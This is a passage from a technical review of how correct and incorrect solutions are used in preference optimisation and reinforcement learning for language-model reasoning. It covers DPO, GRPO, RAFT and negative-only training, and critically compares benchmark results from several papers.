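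Neither the quality of the chosen responses nor the size of their lead over the rejected ones is enough to predict the result of DPO. Llama 3B and Qwen 3B have similar AlpacaEval 2 scores (18.7 and 17.8), and each is about ten points ahead of the smaller model it was paired with. Yet the Tülu checkpoint scored 24.9 after DPO on the Llama pairs and 36.1 after DPO on the Qwen pairs. Selecting the best of five seeds is unlikely to explain an 11-point difference, so the two sets of pairs must differ in how the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues leave open what makes one gap more informative than another.

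## Correct and incorrect solutions in training for reasoning

Mathematics and programming allow a cleaner test of what rejected responses add to training than open-ended questions do, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against a set of tests. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" then depend on correctness rather than on a judge who might favor longer answers.

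However, the check covers only the final result. A solution with a bad step passes if it ends in the right number, and a sound solution fails if the answer key is wrong or the program can't read the solution's answer.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the counterpart of chosen-only SFT. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program discards those with wrong answers, and SFT trains the model on the rest. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) repeats this process with new samples from the current model.

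GRPO also samples a group of solutions to each problem. It gives each solution an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of an above-average solution more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, GRPO is a close relative of DPO. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proves that, leaving aside the KL penalty, its objective for one problem equals

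$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\text{average score of correct solutions} - \text{average score of incorrect ones}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of correct solutions, and a solution's score measures how much more likely its tokens have become since the model wrote it. If one solution in eight is correct, it gets a weight of 0.33 and each wrong one gets 0.05. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the problem contributes nothing.

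### Synthetic solutions in 2024

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared training 7-billion-parameter models with and without wrong solutions. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. The baseline was SFT on these solutions.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions did as well as SFT on GPT-4's solutions to twice as many synthetic problems. This is surprising, since GPT-4 was much better at math. Setlur and colleagues found that the base model already gave its own solutions a higher probability, and they argue that such solutions are easier to learn without memorizing. The model's own solutions gave better results by more than a point even when both datasets had one solution per problem.

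Adding more of these correct solutions for the same problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually raised the error rate. This happens because SFT teaches the model to write every step of a solution that passes the check, including useless steps. A solution to the pens problem might start by noting that twelve pens at 2 dollars cost 24 dollars, then ignore this and work out the right price from the number of packs. On another problem, a step like that might lead to a wrong answer. To test this, Setlur and colleagues inserted more such steps into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the SFT model that had supplied them.

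Training on incorrect solutions fixed the problem, but only when the pairs were chosen carefully. Ordinary DPO, which compares a whole correct solution with a whole incorrect one, didn't improve on SFT even after β was tuned. In the incorrect solution "Each pack costs 2 dollars. Twelve pens make three packs. Three packs cost 6 dollars," only the second sentence is a mistake, but DPO lowers the probability of all three.

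The version that worked, per-step DPO, looks for the step where the solution goes wrong:

1. Sample several incorrect solutions from the SFT model.
2. After each step, let the model continue, and estimate the chance that at least one of five continuations reaches the right answer.
3. Cut the solution off after the first step at which this chance is lowest.
4. Use the shortened solution as the rejected response and a correct solution as the chosen one.

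In the pens example, the rejected response would end with "three packs", so training would not penalize the correct arithmetic after it. Per-step DPO matched the performance of SFT trained on eight times as many synthetic problems. This gain in data efficiency is four times that of SFT on the model's own correct solutions.

These factors make the gains in accuracy sound larger than they were. Setlur and colleagues fitted the SFT error rate as proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. On those curves, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The factors also exclude the compute needed to sample continuations after every step.

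### Reinforcing only right answers or only wrong ones

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied learning from correct and incorrect solutions separately in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight solutions per problem in each round. One run only raised the probability of correct solutions, and another only lowered the probability of incorrect ones.

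They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. It can distinguish models that score the same on a single attempt. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does one that always solves the first problem and never the second. With 256 attempts at each problem, the first model will almost certainly solve both, while the second will still solve only one.

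| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

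Penalizing only wrong answers raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points. Reinforcing only correct solutions raised it almost as much, but the trained model did worse than the starting model when given four or more attempts. The AIME results at 256 attempts are much less certain, because the exam has only 30 problems and the two runs differ by three.

The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering but here had that mode switched off. Negative-only training raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on, while positive-only training didn't improve it. A model that already has a skill but rarely uses it may only need to be trained out of its usual way of answering.

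Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to where the freed probability goes. As in the squeezing effect, most of it goes to alternatives that were already likely, and if a model already solves most of its training problems, those alternatives often include a good one.

Fresh sampling also limits how far training lowers the probability of wrong answers. The model has to write a wrong answer before training can make it less likely, so these updates fade as mistakes become rare. Rafailov and colleagues' "unlikelihood" baseline lacked this limit and kept lowering the probability of the same fixed responses long after the model had stopped writing them. Even with fresh sampling, performance still declined after hundreds of steps of negative-only training, but keeping the correct solutions at a tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline.

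Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size. One half alone may also behave differently than in full training, as in endpoint probing, where PPO's negative half worked against the final answers throughout.

### Two objectives with the same gradient

This result is puzzling because positive-only and negative-only training, as Zhu and colleagues define them, have identical exact gradients. Let $P$ be the probability that the model solves a given problem. Positive-only training minimizes $-P$, while negative-only training minimizes the probability of a wrong answer, $1-P$, and these differ only by a constant. The same cancellation occurs in Pan and colleagues' theorem, where the average gradient over the model's own responses is zero.

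The difference has to come from how training approximates the gradient, and probably much of it from the limited number of samples. Suppose the model always solves a problem, using two methods equally often, and training draws eight samples at a time. Negative-only training has no wrong samples, so it doesn't change the model. Positive-only training reinforces all eight samples, so if five happen to use the first method, that method becomes more common and will probably appear in more of the next eight. These updates cancel on average, but nothing corrects a chance imbalance, so the model can drift toward always using one method.

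This fits the measured entropy (how varied a model's output is), which dropped quickly under positive-only training and stayed near its starting level under negative-only training. The runs also reused each batch for several updates, limited large changes, and averaged over tokens, all of which can make the two gradients differ.

The cancellation helps explain why Shenfeld and colleagues saw little difference between GRPO and SFT on a model's own correct answers. It doesn't apply to offline DPO, because the model being trained doesn't write the responses.

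### How close positive-only training comes to GRPO

If the two halves have the same average gradient, a well-built positive-only method should come close to GRPO on single attempts. Xiong, Yao and colleagues confirmed this in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025). The scores below are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem and each method tuned separately.

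| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ adds two features from PPO to RAFT: a correction for how the model has changed since it generated the samples, and a limit on how far one batch can move the model. Neither feature uses wrong answers, yet together they added 3.8 points on Qwen. Comparing only plain RAFT with GRPO would have shown a gap of 4.0 points, which readers could easily have attributed entirely to the negative gradient.

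Xiong and colleagues attribute the small remaining gap between RAFT and GRPO to a difference in the variety of responses. RAFT improved faster for the first 100 to 200 rounds, but its entropy fell quickly, which limited exploration, and GRPO overtook it. These results don't conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that the main drawback of positive-only training was lower pass@k at many attempts, which Xiong and colleagues didn't report.

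Training on wrong answers could even do harm. Reinforce, which here gives a reward of +1 or −1, scored below RAFT++ on both models. Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's lead over Reinforce to problems on which every sampled solution was wrong. GRPO ignores these problems because all the advantages are zero, whereas Reinforce lowers the probability of every sample. GRPO's division by the standard deviation made little difference. Reinforce-Rej, which drops problems whose samples are all wrong or all right, matches GRPO.

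When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the updates from the individual answers nearly cancel on average, so the combined update is mostly noise, as it is for a problem the model always solves. All-wrong groups are more common when groups are small. A problem that the model solves one time in five produces an all-wrong group 41% of the time with four samples, as in these experiments, but only 17% of the time with the eight that Zhu and colleagues used. This may partly explain why negative-only training worked better for them than Reinforce did here.

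### Training in stages on wrong answers alone

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (June 2025), Mu, Zeng and colleagues tested learning from correct and incorrect solutions separately, using models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They computed GRPO's advantages from the whole group of solutions, then removed either the correct or the incorrect ones before updating the model. The second and fourth columns average four tests that they class as outside the training domain, though two of these are still mathematics.

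| Solutions used | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, other tests | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 41.3 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Both | 36.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 64.7 |
| Incorrect only | 35.0 | 46.1 | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Correct only | 34.0 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 61.3 |

On the smaller model, training on only the correct solutions or only the incorrect ones produced most of the improvement on AIME. On the larger model, positive-only training lowered the AIME score by six points, while the other two runs barely changed it. Continued reinforcement of solved problems can't explain this drop, because the advantages are zero when every solution in a group is correct.

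Mu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model in three stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 24,000 tokens per solution. The model trained only on wrong solutions in all three stages scored 40.2 on AIME 2024, against 40.5 for standard training on both correct and wrong solutions. Across ten tests, it averaged 49.0 against 47.5. Nearly all of that lead came from four tests with distracting text added to the prompt, where it averaged 47.7 against 44.0. On the six ordinary tests, the two models averaged about the same, 49.9 and 49.7.

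Training on only wrong solutions for two stages, then on both correct and wrong solutions in the third, gave the best average, 49.6. In *Olmo 3*, a stage of DPO also helped the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Which mistakes are worth training against

A wrong answer can be nonsense or nearly correct. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce nearly correct ones. The reward was highest for wrong answers that were in the proper format and had reasoning that a reward model rated highly. In one example, the reward model scored the plausible wrong solution at +3.34, above the correct one at +3.21, while an ordinary wrong solution scored −3.13.

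They used these solutions as rejected responses in DPO and the target model's own correct solutions as the chosen ones. In the main comparison, each of these runs started from a model already trained with GRPO. The table gives plain averages over seven benchmarks because the paper's average column divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

| Further training after GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
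|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO against ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO against plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |

Using plausible wrong solutions as the rejected responses gave better results than using ordinary ones on all three models, by 0.9 to 5.0 points. Compared with no further training, the plausible ones raised scores by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, much less than the 2.03% in the paper's abstract, and the ordinary ones made every model worse. The evidence is therefore stronger for avoiding ordinary wrong solutions than for adding plausible ones. The experiment didn't include SFT on the same correct solutions, so it is unclear how much of the small gain came from the rejected ones.

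The contrastive account of GRPO supports the same conclusion. GRPO gives every wrong solution in a group the same weight, even one the model would hardly ever write. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* proposes a loss that most heavily penalizes the wrong solutions to which the model gives the highest probability per token. On a 1.5B model, the method averaged 44.4 over seven benchmarks, compared with 40.0 for GRPO. Replacing its way of comparing solutions with GRPO's simple difference in scores, while keeping the other changes, lowered the average to 42.7. These scores come from each method's best checkpoint on the benchmarks themselves, which inflates all of them.

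### Sparing the correct steps in a wrong solution

Likelihood displacement also occurs in GRPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes a form called lazy likelihood displacement, in which penalizing wrong solutions makes correct ones less likely or keeps their likelihood from rising much. Fresh samples don't prevent this, because correct and wrong solutions to a problem often share whole steps, such as "Each pack costs 2 dollars".

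The remedy estimates which tokens in the wrong solutions are the ones where penalizing them most lowers the probability of the correct solutions, and reduces the penalty on those tokens. This improved GRPO on mathematics for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Like per-step DPO, it spares useful parts of a wrong solution, but it chooses them by their effect on correct solutions, without locating the mistake.

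Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, locate the mistake in a solution by comparing each token's probability with and without the reference answer in the prompt. A token that becomes much less likely with the reference is probably part of an error. As a check, they had Qwen2.5-Math-7B continue from such tokens 16 times. Its accuracy fell from about 57% to 48% as they selected tokens with larger drops in probability.

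Using this signal to adjust GRPO's advantages raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 62.5% with ordinary GRPO to 70.2%, averaged over seven benchmarks. The starting model already solved 62.3%, which is further evidence that ordinary GRPO's single-attempt gains can disappear when a model has many tries. The adjusted method also changes the updates for correct solutions, so the gain can't be attributed only to the updates for incorrect ones.

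### Imitating wrong solutions

All of these methods train the model to make wrong solutions less likely. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead ran ordinary SFT on wrong solutions. They used Qwen3-8B to generate long solutions to mathematics problems and sorted these into correct and incorrect by checking them against the known answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each student model on either the correct or the incorrect set. The general tests are MMLU, a harder version of it, and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

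| Student | Mathematics, correct set | Mathematics, incorrect set | General tests, correct set | General tests, incorrect set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Outside mathematics, student models trained on the incorrect solutions scored 10 to 15 points higher than those trained on the correct ones. Within mathematics, the two sets gave similar results except on the 14B model. Training on both sets together kept most of the benefit of each, and the 14B model scored 67.4 and 76.7.

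Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions contain many valid steps and more varied reasoning, which keeps the student model from learning a narrow template. The loss fell more slowly on these solutions, and the model trained on them had higher output entropy.

But many of the "incorrect" solutions may not have been wrong. When Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the errors, it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics solutions (71%) in the category "Evaluation System". Di and colleagues, who use the same scheme, define that category as a wrong answer key or a failure to read the answer. Solutions that fail the check may also come from harder problems, in which case the two sets would differ in problem difficulty as well as correctness.

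A second experiment, with solutions to MMLU questions, had a much smaller share of these doubtful labels (23%) and a much smaller effect. Students that imitated the incorrect set scored about two points higher in mathematics on average than those that imitated the correct set, but the two largest students showed no gain. The result also didn't carry over to the three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. SFT on wrong solutions lowered the average score of each one in Di and colleagues' table.

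Even so, the benefit for untuned students is a reason not to assume that the negative gradient is responsible whenever wrong solutions improve a model. Part of the improvement may come from the sound reasoning in those solutions, which a student can also learn by imitation.

Setlur and colleagues supply a theoretical version of the same point. They proved that DPO on suitably sampled pairs of steps has the same optimum as maximizing

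$$\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\, \exp(A_i/\beta)$$

averaged over solutions sampled from the SFT model, right and wrong alike. Here $y_i$ is a step and $A_i$ is the amount by which it raises the chance of a correct answer. The exponential is always positive, so this objective imitates every step and merely gives the helpful ones more weight. In principle, then, a model could learn what per-step DPO teaches without any downward push, provided something tells it which steps helped.
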